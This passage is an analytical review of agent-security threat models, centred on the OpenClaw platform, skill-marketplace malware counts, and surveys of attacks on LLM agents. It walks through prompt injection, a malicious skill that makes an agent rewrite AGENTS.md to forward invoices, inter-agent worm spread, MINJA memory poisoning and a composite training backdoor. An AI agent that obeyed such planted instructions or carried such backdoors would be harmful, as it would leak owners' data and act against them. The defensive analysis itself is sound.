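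The first row shows how much the choice of attacker matters. OpenClaw used to check its list of permitted users against each sender's display name as well as their permanent account identifier. If an owner permitted the Nextcloud Talk user "alice" to command the agent, anyone who changed their display name to "alice" could command it too. Suwansathit and colleagues found 13 advisories with this cause across many chat platforms. Zhang and colleagues' threat model has no boundary here because its attacker is already a legitimate member of the channel, so even a perfect identity check would let the attacker through.

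OpenClaw's maintainers describe session isolation inconsistently. They list it as a trust boundary in their threat model, with an identifier for each combination of agent, channel and correspondent. In their separate trust model, they write that this identifier routes messages but grants no authority, and they list treating it as a boundary between users among common misreadings. If a tester found that one session could read another, that would be a breach under the threat model but normal behaviour under the trust model.

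The external content boundary covers web pages, emails and webhooks, which are automated messages from other services. Zhang and colleagues' context boundary also covers chat messages, since in their account the model gives every participant's words the same weight. Suwansathit and colleagues include everything the model reads, and this wider definition is better at catching unusual routes for hostile text. In four of the advisories, the text arrived through Slack channel metadata, error log headers, link names and folder names. A developer could easily overlook these because none looks like fetched content.

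Two of the models include a supply chain boundary, but they use the term for different things. The maintainers describe what happens before a skill is available. ClawHub requires a GitHub account at least 14 days old, scans the files and, in the November edition, has a language model review them for risky behaviour. Zhang and colleagues describe what happens after installation, when the skill has the agent's full privileges with no sandbox and nothing has verified a publisher's signature. These accounts are compatible, but a report that "the supply chain boundary held" could mean either that a scanner caught the skill or that the skill ran and did no damage.

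Only Zhang and colleagues draw boundaries inside the agent's workspace. They rank its text by authority, with the persona and operating instructions at the top, skills in the middle and memory files at the bottom. Nothing enforces this order, so a skill can tell the agent to edit a file that ranks above it. OpenClaw's maintainers draw none there because they regard an installed skill as already inside the trust boundary. Their security policy also classes memory files as trusted operator state, and Suwansathit and colleagues give a loaded skill the same trust as the operator. The same memory file can therefore be the least trusted text in one threat model and fully trusted in another. Zhang and colleagues rank text by how much it influences the language model, while the policy classes it by who the maintainers assume can write it.

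For tools, the maintainers point to a container or to approval of individual commands. Zhang and colleagues assume the default settings, under which the model alone decides what to run. Suwansathit and colleagues divide the same area into four surfaces because so many advisories concern particular flaws in the checks. In one case, OpenClaw blocked the sorting program `sort` from running with the option `--compress-program`, but the filter missed the abbreviation `--compress-prog`, which `sort` also accepts. This detail helps someone repairing the filter but makes little difference to an owner on the default settings, which don't use the filter.

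### Messages between agents

Neither edition of the maintainers' threat model lists spread between agents as a threat. The documentation lists six data flows, all connecting the agent to a channel, a tool, a website, the gateway or ClawHub. Agents on one gateway can message each other by default, but the threat model omits spread between them because its rule of one trust boundary per gateway puts them all on the same side of that boundary. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* likewise treats OpenClaw as a single agent and describes unconstrained messaging between agents as a problem for future versions.

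The rule gives a consistent answer for agents with a single owner. It doesn't help when agents with different owners share a group chat, which is where Zhang and colleagues' worm spreads. Each of those agents has its own gateway, so the worm crosses from one trust boundary to another, carried by a message from a permitted sender.

Suwansathit and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and mark inter-agent communication as exploitable at all six stages. They call it an amplifier because an attacker who controls one agent could use the channel to attempt any stage against the next. By that reasoning, they should also mark plugin distribution at all six, since by their own account a loaded skill can ask the model to run commands, change files and contact outside servers with the operator's authority. They mark it at only three (initial access, context manipulation and impact). So inter-agent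 communication is marked at every stage partly because they applied a looser rule to it.

The one advisory on that surface describes a real weakness in how OpenClaw labeled messages between agents. OpenClaw stored each message in the recipient's conversation under the "user" role, because model providers expect turns to alternate between user and assistant, and nothing else marked where the message came from. If a stranger's text had compromised the support agent from the earlier example, the private agent would have received the support agent's requests as if the owner had typed them, and OpenClaw could have saved them to memory as the owner's words.

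The maintainers fixed this by recording whether each message came from an outside user, another session or the system. Messages from other sessions now reach the model with a short note in front, and the code that builds memories skips them. The private agent has better information, but it can still obey these messages. In keeping with their trust model, the maintainers treated the missing label as the defect and left the channel between sessions open.

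Suwansathit and colleagues define the surface with that single advisory as communication between coordinated agents in one deployment, so the count doesn't measure how often agents can infect each other. They assign a message that reaches an agent through a group chat to the channel input surface, whether a person or another agent wrote it. Zhang and colleagues' worm would therefore enter through channel input, which has 119 advisories, and would most likely not add to the count of one for communication between agents.

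### A skill that rewrites the start-up instructions

Suppose a dishonest publisher uploads a mail skill to ClawHub. Its setup step tells the agent to add a few lines to AGENTS.md, the file of operating instructions that loads in every session. The lines tell the agent to forward each new invoice to an outside address. The owner installs the skill and asks for help with the mail, and the agent follows the setup step and edits the file. From the next session on, the agent treats the publisher's lines as though the owner had written them. Uninstalling the skill wouldn't remove the lines, because they are now in the owner's file.

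The next table places each step according to the definitions in the three models.

| Step | OpenClaw | Zhang and colleagues | Suwansathit and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The owner installs the skill | Malicious skill installation | Supply chain boundary | Plugin distribution, at initial access |
| The agent follows the setup step | Malicious skill installation | Skill boundary | Context window, at context manipulation |
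| The agent edits AGENTS.md | Possibly configuration tampering | Skill and tool boundaries | Tool dispatch, at execution |
| The next session loads the new lines | No separate threat | Configuration boundary | Context window, at context manipulation |

The maintainers rate malicious skills as critical and give them the highest priority. They rate the remaining risk from configuration tampering, in which an attacker changes the agent's settings to keep access, as only medium because the attack "requires local access". The only existing defence they list is file permissions. Their reasoning fails for this skill because the agent has local access even though the publisher doesn't, and the file permissions let the agent edit its own workspace. The maintainers name agent settings and tool policies as the affected parts, so it is also unclear whether they would count AGENTS.md as configuration.

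Despite the critical rating, the maintainers would probably close a report about this skill. In May 2026, OpenClaw's documentation stated that nothing was explicitly out of scope for the threat model. By November it referred readers to the project's security policy for exclusions. According to OpenClaw's *docs(security): clarify trusted plugin boundary*, a change to that policy, a report has to show that somebody bypassed a boundary, for instance by loading a plugin without authentication. Malicious behaviour by a plugin the owner installed isn't enough. OpenClaw also excludes attacks by prompt injection alone, which would count against the report too.

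Closing the report is defensible. A bug report is useful if it leads to a repair, and the maintainers already know that skills run without a sandbox and list building one among their most urgent recommendations. But the policy treats anyone who can write to the workspace as a trusted operator. Here the agent writes to it on behalf of an untrusted publisher, which is another case of the confused deputy problem.

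The maintainers treat the gateway's configuration file differently from AGENTS.md. An OpenClaw advisory in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes how a compromised model with access to the gateway tool could make lasting changes to the configuration, including to settings that control which commands may run. OpenClaw had a list of settings the model must not change, but the list had not kept up as new settings were added. The advisory places a trust boundary between the model and the operator. So if the mail skill persuaded the agent to get around the list and weaken the command policy, the maintainers would treat that as a vulnerability, whereas a line in AGENTS.md that sends the owner's invoices to a stranger is probably out of scope. Both changes survive a restart and can cause the owner a loss, but the maintainers distinguish between them because ordinary software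 enforces the gateway's settings and can reliably protect them.

Zhang and colleagues would count the edit as a partial success at most. Their worm writes to two places in AGENTS.md, the start-up section and the rules for group chats, and the mail skill needs only the first. More importantly, the skill steals invoices without spreading, so the agent never counts as infected. If the publisher added a rule telling the agent to recommend the skill to every agent it met in a group chat, and the agent followed it, the same theft would count as part of a full infection. This definition makes sense for a study of worms but would be a poor one for an owner whose main concern is the invoices.

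Suwansathit and colleagues do not include a stage for keeping access, although the maintainers' threat model does. They could put the altered file under context manipulation, which includes poisoned sources that the LLM reads again later, or under impact, which includes persistent backdoors. They also list start-up instructions under both plugin distribution and the context window. None of these placements makes the attack a breach. Their counts depend on whether somebody files an advisory, and the maintainers' policy makes that unlikely.

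### What the advisory counts can show

The counts are most useful for finding mistakes that recur. The 13 advisories about display names arose because developers writing code for different chat platforms each trusted a name that its owner could change. Suwansathit and colleagues argue convincingly that one shared function for checking identity would have prevented all of them. But a total is hard to interpret. This one design error produced 13 advisories because OpenClaw supports many platforms, and it would have produced one if they had all used the same code.

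The sorting of the advisories is also uncertain. Suwansathit and colleagues explain what each surface covers, but they give no rules for advisories that fit two surfaces and don't report whether two people sorted the same advisories alike. In their discussion, the four advisories about Slack metadata, log headers, link names and folder names appear both under the context window and in the part on model providers and inter-agent communication. The paper also discusses seventeen sandbox advisories under tool dispatch but counts them separately in its summary table. Moving four advisories would hardly affect the gateway's total of 121, but it could raise the total for inter-agent communication from one to five.

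Some advisories may not describe a flaw. Vulners' *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* reproduces one that only clarifies that plugins are trusted code and may run commands.

Above all, **the counts depend on where researchers looked**. A coordinated audit produced 73 advisories by 16 February 2026. Another 150 had appeared by the end of that month, and 247 more by 15 April. Suwansathit and colleagues compare the full set with a February snapshot of 190. Between the two, the command policy fell from the largest category, with 24% of the advisories, to the third largest, with 16%, even though researchers had found 31 more flaws in it. Plugin distribution rose from 7 advisories to 28. New code may explain some of this, but a ranking that changes so quickly is a weak basis for deciding which part of OpenClaw is most dangerous.

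Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the low advisory counts for new surfaces, including inter-agent communication, to novelty rather than an absence of risk. They may be right, but the data can't confirm it. A single advisory is consistent with a safe interface, a dangerous one that few people have examined, or one whose problems the maintainers regard as intended behaviour. Distinguishing between these would require knowing how many hours researchers spent on each surface and how many reports the maintainers rejected.

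Missing protections are even harder to see in the data, because an advisory usually records a check that failed. The command policy, which is off by default, has 77 advisories. OpenClaw has no check between a skill and AGENTS.md, so no advisory can record a failed check there.

This leaves out attacks like the malicious skill that Suwansathit and colleagues examined in detail. The skill was advertised as a source of Yahoo Finance data, but its instructions only led the agent to tell the user to install a supposedly necessary program, which was malware. Because the user ran the program by hand, none of OpenClaw's command checks applied. The skill came to light through an ordinary GitHub issue, the same channel people use to report routine bugs.

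## What reviews of the research found

Three groups assumed different attackers and trust boundaries for the same platform, OpenClaw. Literature reviews cover many studies, so they can show how widespread this problem is in agent security. Several describe the research as fragmented. However, most of their counts measure which topics researchers study, and studies of the same topic can still use incompatible threat models.

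### Nineteen representative studies

Xu and Chen divide an agent framework into four layers. The context and instruction layer is what the model reads, the tool and action layer is what the agent can do, and the state and persistence layer is what the agent keeps between tasks. The ecosystem and automation layer includes plugins, marketplaces, outside services, scheduled jobs and other agents. The order of the layers follows an attack from hostile text to harmful action, then to altered memory and other systems. This order fits the hostile invoice better than a malicious skill, which starts in the last layer.

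They then compare 19 studies that they consider representative and give each a main layer. Some studies also carry a second label.

| Main layer | Studies | How many carry a state or ecosystem label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context and instruction | 7 | 2 |
| Tool and action | 6 | 2 |
| State and persistence | 2 | 2 |
| Ecosystem and automation | 2 | 2 |
| Cross-layer | 2 | Not specified |

Xu and Chen conclude that research concentrates heavily on context and tools, which account for 13 of the 19 studies. But four of those 13 also concern state or the ecosystem. In *Trojan's Whisper*, for example, Liu and colleagues plant instructions in files that OpenClaw loads at start-up, so the attack depends on lasting state as much as on context. If we count second labels as well as first, nine studies deal only with context and tools, and eight deal at least partly with state or the ecosystem.

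The sample is too small for a precise claim about the field, since moving one study to another layer changes a layer's share by five percentage points. Xu and Chen also don't explain how they searched for studies or what made a study representative. One of their two studies on state, *Generative Agents* by Park and colleagues, is about simulated characters whose memories shape their behaviour, not about attacks.

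Their comparison of the 19 studies does not test their statement about missing threat models. It lists each study's year, layer, attack, defence and method of evaluation, but not its attacker or its trust boundaries. They make the statement when discussing the ecosystem layer, and it names plugin supply chains, trust boundaries, automated execution and spread between agents. For attacks on that layer, they cite a study of poisoned skills and another of attacks through agents' messages, but nothing for attacks on trust boundaries or on scheduled and unattended work. For those two topics, the problem may be that few studies exist, rather than that many studies have mismatched threat models.

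Xu and Chen suggest, without offering data, that researchers favour attacks on the context window because these are easier to model and reproduce, often within one interaction. Their explanation is plausible, since a test of a poisoned memory has to run long enough for the agent to use the memory.

### A review with a stated search

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) is a larger review that gives a better idea of where the gaps are. Chu searched four databases for work from January 2021 to April 2026, found 1,634 records and kept 116 papers after screening. Chu classified the papers by seven layers (the model, its reasoning, memory, tools, coordination between agents, the ecosystem and governance) and four timescales. The first three timescales cover attacks that take effect within one call to the model, within one session or across sessions.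 The fourth and slowest covers attacks that wait in the model's weights or training data for a trigger, and harms with no distinct hostile input.

Some papers belong in more than one cell, so the grid has 144 entries. Only nine entries (6.3%) fall in the six cells that combine the upper three layers with the two slowest timescales, compared with about 31 if entries were spread evenly. An even spread is unlikely, because some combinations may be rare or hard to study, but the gap is large.

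Plugins and groups of agents receive a fair amount of attention in Chu's sample when papers are counted by layer alone. Chu counts 38 papers on attacks against the lower four layers, or between nine and ten per layer, and 26 on attacks against coordination and the ecosystem, or 13 per layer. Researchers rarely study slow attacks on plugins and groups of agents, such as a skill that behaves well for a month before doing harm.

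In selecting papers, Chu waived the usual minimum of 20 citations for recent preprints and admitted 26 papers because they addressed thinly covered areas, which makes neglected topics look more studied than they are. Chu also assigned doubtful cases to the lower layer and the faster timescale, which has the opposite effect. One person did all the sorting. The survey counts 44 papers from January 2025 to April 2026 in one passage, but the yearly totals in its chart add up to 53. The neglected topics' share of papers stayed below 9% in Chu's sensitivity tests, so the main pattern probably holds despite these problems.

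The search also left out vendor advisories, red-team reports and most talks at hacker conferences. It would therefore miss material like the 470 OpenClaw advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues sorted, which contain much of what is known about defects in a platform in real use.

Chu found that none of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that last across sessions or wait for a trigger. This finding is more useful for deciding what to build next, and it supports Xu and Chen's complaint that most benchmarks stop after a single turn or a short task. It is easy to check because Chu released the coding of each paper and a single counterexample would refute it.

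Evidence that the studies' threat models disagree is harder to find. Ling, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure LLM Agents*, describe the research as fragmented across attack families, layers of defence and application domains. Agreement among reviewers is some evidence of fragmentation, but reviewers have a reason to find it, because fragmentation justifies a review. Xu and Chen compare their own survey with seven earlier works on four features, and only theirs gets full marks on any feature.

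### Describing a single attack

Chu's grid shows which component an attack targets and how long the attack takes. MINJA, for example, targets agents that store past requests and reuse them as examples. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the attack with an online shop. A malicious customer asks the order-tracking agent about order A and adds text that leads it to reason about order B instead. The agent stores this reasoning. Over several requests, the attacker trims the added text until only the misleading steps remain in memory. Later, another customer asks when order A will arrive, and the agent gives the delivery date of order B.

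Chu classifies the MINJA attack under "memory" and "across sessions". Readers can use these labels to find gaps in the literature, but they would need more detail to reproduce the attack. A fuller classification would also record the attacker's position, knowledge and goal.

| Part of the label | MINJA against the order-tracking agent |
| --- | --- |
| Position | A customer who can send requests and read the replies, but cannot edit the memory directly |
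| Knowledge | Which order another customer is likely to ask about, but not how the agent works inside |
| Goal | The other customer receives the delivery date of the wrong order |
| Persistence | Across sessions, for as long as the record stays in memory |

From this label, a tester can tell that a login page won't help, because the attacker is a legitimate customer. The label still omits the most important trust boundary, between one customer's memory and another's. If the shop kept those memories separate, the attack would affect only the attacker.

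It also lacks a success criterion. Chu reports that MINJA got a hostile record into the agent's memory in 98.2% of attempts. The other customer suffers only if the agent later retrieves that record and follows it, so the figure doesn't measure the share of customers who would get a wrong date.

### Attempts at a unified model

The survey by Ferrag and colleagues is a taxonomy of attacks on agent ecosystems. It groups more than thirty techniques into four domains: manipulated input, compromised models, attacks on systems and privacy, and weaknesses in protocols. Ferrag and colleagues claim that it is the first unified, end-to-end threat model for these ecosystems, and that it formalises what attackers can do and what they want. But the survey has equations for individual attacks and never defines an attacker in general, so it gives later researchers no general definition to adopt.

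Their most complete definition is of a composite backdoor, an attack that Huang and colleagues devised. A prompt has several components, p₁ to pₙ, such as a system instruction and a user's question. The attacker picks a trigger phrase δ for each component and a function h that inserts it, which gives the poisoned prompt

p₊ = {h₁(p₁, δ₁), h₂(p₂, δ₂), …, hₙ(pₙ, δₙ)}

The attacker then trains the model to minimise the sum of three errors, one for each goal. The model should answer clean prompts correctly, give the attacker's chosen answer when every trigger is present, and answer correctly when only some triggers are present. The last goal stops the backdoor from activating by accident and being discovered.

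The definition is exact, but it describes an attacker who controls part of the model's training. The caterer who sends a hostile invoice and the publisher of a malicious skill have no such control, so researchers who study them would need a new definition.

The survey by Ferrag and colleagues is also vague on the topics that Xu and Chen name. It lists 14 kinds of attack on four agent protocols, including MCP and A2A, and describes the impact of each and a remedy. For supply-chain attacks, it recommends signed code and integrity monitoring. It doesn't specify whether the publisher is honest, so a tester can't tell where to put the trust boundary.

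They include no attack that depends on automated execution without a person present. As a defence, they suggest that future protocols could grant short-lived permissions for particular tool calls without human intervention. An attacker who can trigger such a call would benefit from the permission, so a threat model would need to cover that.

The review lists spread between agents as a separate entry, cross-agent prompt injection, and describes its impact as "cascading malicious actions across agents". It does not specify whether a second agent counts as compromised when it reads the hostile text, acts on it or passes it on. Zhang and colleagues defined this for their worm, and a tester needs a definition before counting compromised agents.

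The survey's abstract has since changed. According to the version in *Threats in LLM Powered AI Agents Workflows*, the survey formally describes the attacker's capabilities and objectives for each category of attack. That would be an improvement, but describing a separate attacker for each category falls far short of a single threat model for the ecosystem.

Work with a narrower scope has made more progress. *AgentRFC* (2026), which tests agent protocols, starts with a standard attacker from network security, who can intercept, change, replay and insert any message. It adds attackers who hide instructions in a tool's output, forge the description of a tool or agent, or extend a permission beyond its original scope. For example, an owner's agent might let a support agent read the owner's calendar, and the support agent might pass that permission to a third agent. According to *AgentRFC*, A2A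 has no mechanism to detect or prevent this.

The formal models in *AgentRFC* also separate the attacker's actions from the ordinary steps of the protocol, so when a check finds a sequence of events that breaks a security rule, the sequence shows whether the failure required an attacker. Investigators who apply the US agencies' definition of a control incident must make a similar distinction, usually with much worse records.

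*Formal Guide to AIOracles* (2026) addresses access control, the rules for what an agent may read and do. It starts from the premise that existing proposals are hard to compare because they have no shared formal basis, and it offers a security game as that basis. Security games are a standard tool in cryptography, with fixed rules for what the attacker may do and when the attacker wins. This one has a separate requirement, completeness, for how the system behaves when nobody is attacking, since an agent that refuses every request is secure but useless. Using this framework, the guide finds that existing ways of keeping training data confidential fundamentally conflict with completeness.

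*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) is broader and less exact. It divides an attack into seven stages: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and actions on the attacker's objective. Lateral movement means spreading from one system to the next, so researchers who use these stages must at least record whether an attack spread. Of 36 prominent studies and incidents, at least 21 involved attacks that passed through four or more stages. Prominent cases are likely to be the elaborate ones, so this count is little help in estimating how common such attacks are. It does show that explaining how hostile text first enters the model covers only the beginning of many documented attacks.

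### Why the studies differ

The reviews contain many examples of researchers' choices that make results hard to combine, though some of those choices are sensible for the individual study. No survey of researchers explains why they choose different threat models.

Researchers often attack a particular product. Of the 19 studies that Xu and Chen compare, three concern OpenClaw. Ferrag and colleagues describe attacks on ElizaOS, which runs agents for blockchain finance, and on GitHub's MCP server. The owner of an ElizaOS agent may lose money through an unauthorised transfer. In the GitHub attack, a hostile report in a public code repository leads the agent to copy private code into public view. A good threat model ought to reflect these differences, and it is a mistake to present a result from one product as a fact about agents in general.

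Reviewers also file the same attack in different places. A poisoned memory appears in these schemes as follows.

| Work | Where a poisoned memory belongs |
| --- | --- |
| Xu and Chen | State and persistence layer |
| Chu | Memory layer, across sessions |
| Ferrag and colleagues | Compromised models, and again as "memory subversion" among attacks on A2A |
| *The Promptware Kill Chain* | Persistence stage |

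Most of these terms describe the same idea, but "compromised models" is more misleading because a poisoned memory leaves the model itself untouched. An owner who replaced the model and kept the memory would still have the problem. Some reviews also use one term for different things. In one table, Ferrag and colleagues give the name BadAgent to two backdoor attacks by different teams. Chu objects that earlier taxonomies use "adversarial inputs" for both a mathematical disturbance of the model's inputs and a planted document, although an engineer would have to defend against them in different parts of the system.

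Benchmarks limit what researchers measure. Xu and Chen mark seven of their 19 studies as benchmark-based, including AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. The only study in their list that focuses on messages between agents is not among the seven. A researcher with a new defence will naturally test it on an existing benchmark, and so adopts that benchmark's assumptions about the attacker. Until there is a benchmark for spread between agents, each team that studies it has to define its own attacker and measure of success.

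Many evaluations use an attacker who does not adapt to the defence. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) tests defences with hostile text built from fixed templates. Its attacker has no prior knowledge of the agent or its model and can change only static resources, such as a web page that stays the same throughout the task. Such tests are easy to repeat and fairly represent someone who sends the same email to thousands of strangers, but a defence that does well in them could still do badly against someone who can install it and practise against it. Ferrag and colleagues report that Zhan, Fang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, adapted their attacks to eight defences and got past each of them more than half the time.

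False positives, where a defence blocks something harmless, receive less attention than successful attacks. Ferrag and colleagues report that a defence by Jiang and colleagues reduced the success of one attack by more than 74%, but they don't mention how many harmless requests it refused. Both figures are needed to judge a defence, because a filter that deleted all of a user's email would also stop every attack sent by email.

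A reader can sometimes calculate the missing figure. In another study they summarise, Alber and colleagues built a screen for medical misinformation that caught 91.9% of harmful content and had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful items that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The two results imply that roughly one flagged item in five was harmless. An owner might accept that rate for medical advice but not for invoices.

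Finally, researchers from AI and from software security assume different attackers. The attacker in *AgentRFC* controls the whole network, whereas the attacker in the template study cannot change anything once the task has begun. Encryption and authentication help against the first attacker but not the second. Either group can therefore produce strong evidence that a system is safe even though the other group's attack still works.

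### Two success rates side by side

Ferrag and colleagues list success rates from eight studies in a single column, but the rates are not all directly comparable because some attackers started with more access than others. The composite backdoor succeeded 100% of the time in an experiment where the attackers had already poisoned 3% of the model's training examples. Adaptive prompt injection succeeded at least 50% of the time, and those attackers only had to put text where an agent would read it.

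Suppose 1,000 people run agents. One attacker gets a model with a backdoor onto ten of their machines and can set off the trigger on all ten. With a 100% success rate, this attack affects ten people. Another attacker sends hostile invoices to all 1,000 and has a 50% success rate, so this attack affects 500 people, fifty times as many as the first.

Now suppose the poisoned model becomes popular and runs on 900 machines, while mail filters stop all but 20 of the invoices. The backdoor affects 900 people and the invoices affect ten, so the ranking reverses even though neither success rate has changed. A success rate measures only what happens after the attacker has reached the starting position the study assumes. To compare the two attacks, a reader would also need to know how often real attackers reach that position.

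The two studies also count different events. Huang and colleagues' 100% success rate comes from a dataset of texts sorted by emotion, where an attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested attacks on an agent with tools. Even with perfect data on how many people each attacker could reach, the comparison would be between a mislabeled sentence and an action taken with somebody's account.

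## Skill marketplaces: malicious skills and scanners

An attack through a malicious skill starts when somebody publishes the skill in a marketplace, so counts of malicious listings give some idea of how often attackers complete this first step. Published estimates of the share of bad skills range from 0.16% in one large academic study to 26% in another. Much of the gap comes from differences in what researchers count as bad. Many estimates also depend on automated scanners, which often disagree and raise many false alarms.

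### ClawHavoc

In late January 2026, the security company Koi began auditing ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill registry. It found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 it examined, or 11.9%, according to The Hacker News. All but six belonged to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as tools such as cryptocurrency wallets and YouTube utilities, and their instructions told users to first install a supposedly necessary program, which was malware that stole passwords, keys and other credentials. The Yahoo Finance skill that Suwansathit and colleagues examined worked the same way.

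The campaign was easy to run because publishers then needed only a GitHub account at least a week old. By 5 February, the security company Antiy had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). One account had published 677 of them.

Other security companies published different totals. SlowMist counted 472. Cisco put the number above 800, or roughly 20% of the registry, according to *SKILLLITE* (2026). Snyk's *Technical Report* (2026) reports only 76, because its researchers confirmed each case by hand and did not have time to review everything their detectors flagged.

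All of these companies sell security products or services, so they have a commercial interest in alarming numbers. There is little doubt that the campaign was real, since researchers at OpenSourceMalware also reported it and found that the skills all relied on the same attacker-controlled server. The totals are harder to check because Snyk and Antiy did not release the skills they counted, as *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out.

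The totals also depend on how people count copies. Snyk counted a skill again each time somebody republished it under a new name or account. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from public sources and found that two accounts had published 81% of them. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) removed the duplicates from that collection in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* and had 193 skills left. A large total may therefore mean that a few people uploaded the same skills many times, in which case a marketplace could remove most of them by closing a few accounts.

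### Malicious, flawed and risky skills

Suppose a marketplace offers three mail skills. The first secretly sends the owner's invoices to its publisher. The second installs a helper package without pinning its version, so a hostile update to the package could reach the owner. The third asks for access to the whole disk when it needs only one folder. Only the first is malicious, but all three could count towards the best-known figure for unsafe skills, 26%.

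That figure comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild*, in which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 31,132 skills in December 2025. The skills came from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two marketplaces that collect skills from public code repositories, not from ClawHub. The researchers looked for 14 patterns, from hidden instructions to packages without a fixed version, and found at least one in 8,126 skills (26.1%). They call all 14 patterns vulnerabilities, and say their method cannot reliably separate deliberate malice from careless code or from patterns that merely could enable harm. On 200 skills that two researchers labeled by hand, 86.7% of the method's alarms were correct, and it caught 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. After allowing for these errors, they estimate that between 23% and 30% of skills are vulnerable.

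The audit also found a high-severity pattern in 5.2% of skills, which Liu and colleagues took as a strong sign of malicious intent. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of the same two marketplaces a month later, makes that interpretation doubtful. The researchers used pattern matching to select 4,287 candidates from 98,380 skills, then ran each one in an isolated container with decoy credentials and recorded what it did. Two reviewers agreed that 157 of the 762 skills that did something suspicious were malicious. That is 0.16% of the collection, about one thirtieth of the share the December audit marked as high severity. The two collections differ in size and filtering, but not by enough to explain the gap.

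The 157 confirmed skills are a minimum, because each test run was limited to 60 seconds and a skill that waited longer before doing harm would have passed. When the researchers rechecked a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% were attacks they had missed and 93.2% contained dormant triggers. If the sample is typical, the missed attacks would raise the total to about 235 skills, or 0.24%. If every dormant trigger also hid an attack, which is an extreme assumption, the total would be about 4,100, or 4.2%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on code that never ran during the test.

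The figure of 157 may also be too high. Yang and colleagues reviewed the same skills and confirmed only 95 as malicious. They judged 34 to be harmless, and the other 28 to be either risky but legitimate in purpose or unclear in intent. The marketplaces had removed all 157, which Liu and colleagues cited as independent support for their labels, but an operator warned by security researchers may well remove a doubtful skill just to be safe.

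The share of skills reported as unsafe can depend heavily on the definition used, even within a single company's scan. Snyk's 76 confirmed cases are 1.9% of the 3,984 skills it scanned. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report in *Context Matters* that Snyk also found critical flaws in 13.4% of those skills and lesser problems, such as access keys written into the code, in 36.8%.

Holzbauer and colleagues assembled the largest of these collections, with 238,180 skills, and tested whether flagged skills still look suspicious in context. For skills that two scanners had both flagged, they used a language model to compare each one with the rest of its GitHub project. For example, a skill that probes a network for weaknesses is less surprising in a project that makes security tools. Of 2,887 flagged cases, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

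This result is good evidence that scanners overstate the problem, but it has limits. The 0.52% is a share of flagged skills, so it cannot be compared with the 0.16%. Holzbauer and colleagues had to leave out ClawHub, where ClawHavoc took place, because its skills have no GitHub project to compare. An attacker could also build a convincing project around a malicious skill. Two reviewers checked 18 of the flagged projects and judged them all harmless, but a sample that small is compatible with a true malicious rate as high as 15%.

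The next table sets the main counts side by side.

| Source | Bad skills | Skills examined | Share | What counts as bad | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koi Security | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% | Malicious skills | Security company |
| Snyk | 76 | 3,984 | 1.9% | Malicious skills confirmed by hand | Security company |
| Liu and colleagues, December 2025 | 8,126 | 31,132 | 26.1% | Any of 14 patterns | Academic; Holzbauer and colleagues could not find the promised data |
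| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | 157 | 98,380 | 0.16% | Malicious behaviour that two reviewers confirmed | Academic, with public data that others have reused |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 15 | 2,887 flagged cases | 0.52% | Still suspicious in the context of its project | Academic workshop paper, with public code |

The January study is the best starting point for estimating the share of malicious skills, because the researchers observed what the skills did and other teams have been able to check the labels. It doesn't cover ClawHub, where the share was probably much higher during ClawHavoc.

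A shared definition would have to separate intent from harm. Yang and colleagues do this with four categories. A skill is malicious if its author meant to compromise the user, suspicious if the intent is unclear, risky if the purpose is legitimate but the behaviour could cause damage, and benign otherwise. The mail skill that steals invoices would be malicious, and the other two would probably be risky. Marketplaces could then remove malicious skills, ask developers to repair risky ones, and have a person review suspicious ones.

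Some skills would still be hard to categorize. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports that 83% of its detector's decided alarms were correct if only malicious skills counted, and 89% if security testing tools counted too. Categories based on a skill's contents also miss the 121 skills that Holzbauer and colleagues traced to seven abandoned GitHub repositories. A stranger could have taken over those repositories and replaced the skills, even if the existing skills were harmless.

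### Scanners on live marketplaces

Most marketplaces now scan skills automatically. ClawHub uses NVIDIA's SkillSpector, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and a scanner of its own, while skills.sh uses products from Snyk, Socket and Gen. The two marketplaces that Liu and colleagues studied have no scanner.

The scanners rarely agree on which skills to flag. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that 61,990 skills on ClawHub had results from three scanners in June 2026: one based on a language model, one that matches rules, and VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus products. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446. Most flags were mild, with the language-model scanner labeling 22,862 skills suspicious and just one malicious. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402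 skills, and all five flagged 33.

The scanners look for different things, so some disagreement is expected. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports that skills with a malicious verdict mostly had malware in their bundled code, whereas SkillSpector focuses on risks specific to agents, such as instructions that mislead the model. An owner who sees one warning and two clean results can't tell whether the other two scanners checked for that problem.

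A scanner can also warn so often that its advice loses value. SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills that Yang and colleagues analysed. Even if 11.9% of those skills were malicious, the share Koi found at the height of ClawHavoc, and SkillSpector caught every one, it would still be warning owners against 38% of the skills that are not malicious. Some of those may be risky enough to deserve a warning, but "do not install" is a poor way to express that risk.

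### Scanners under test

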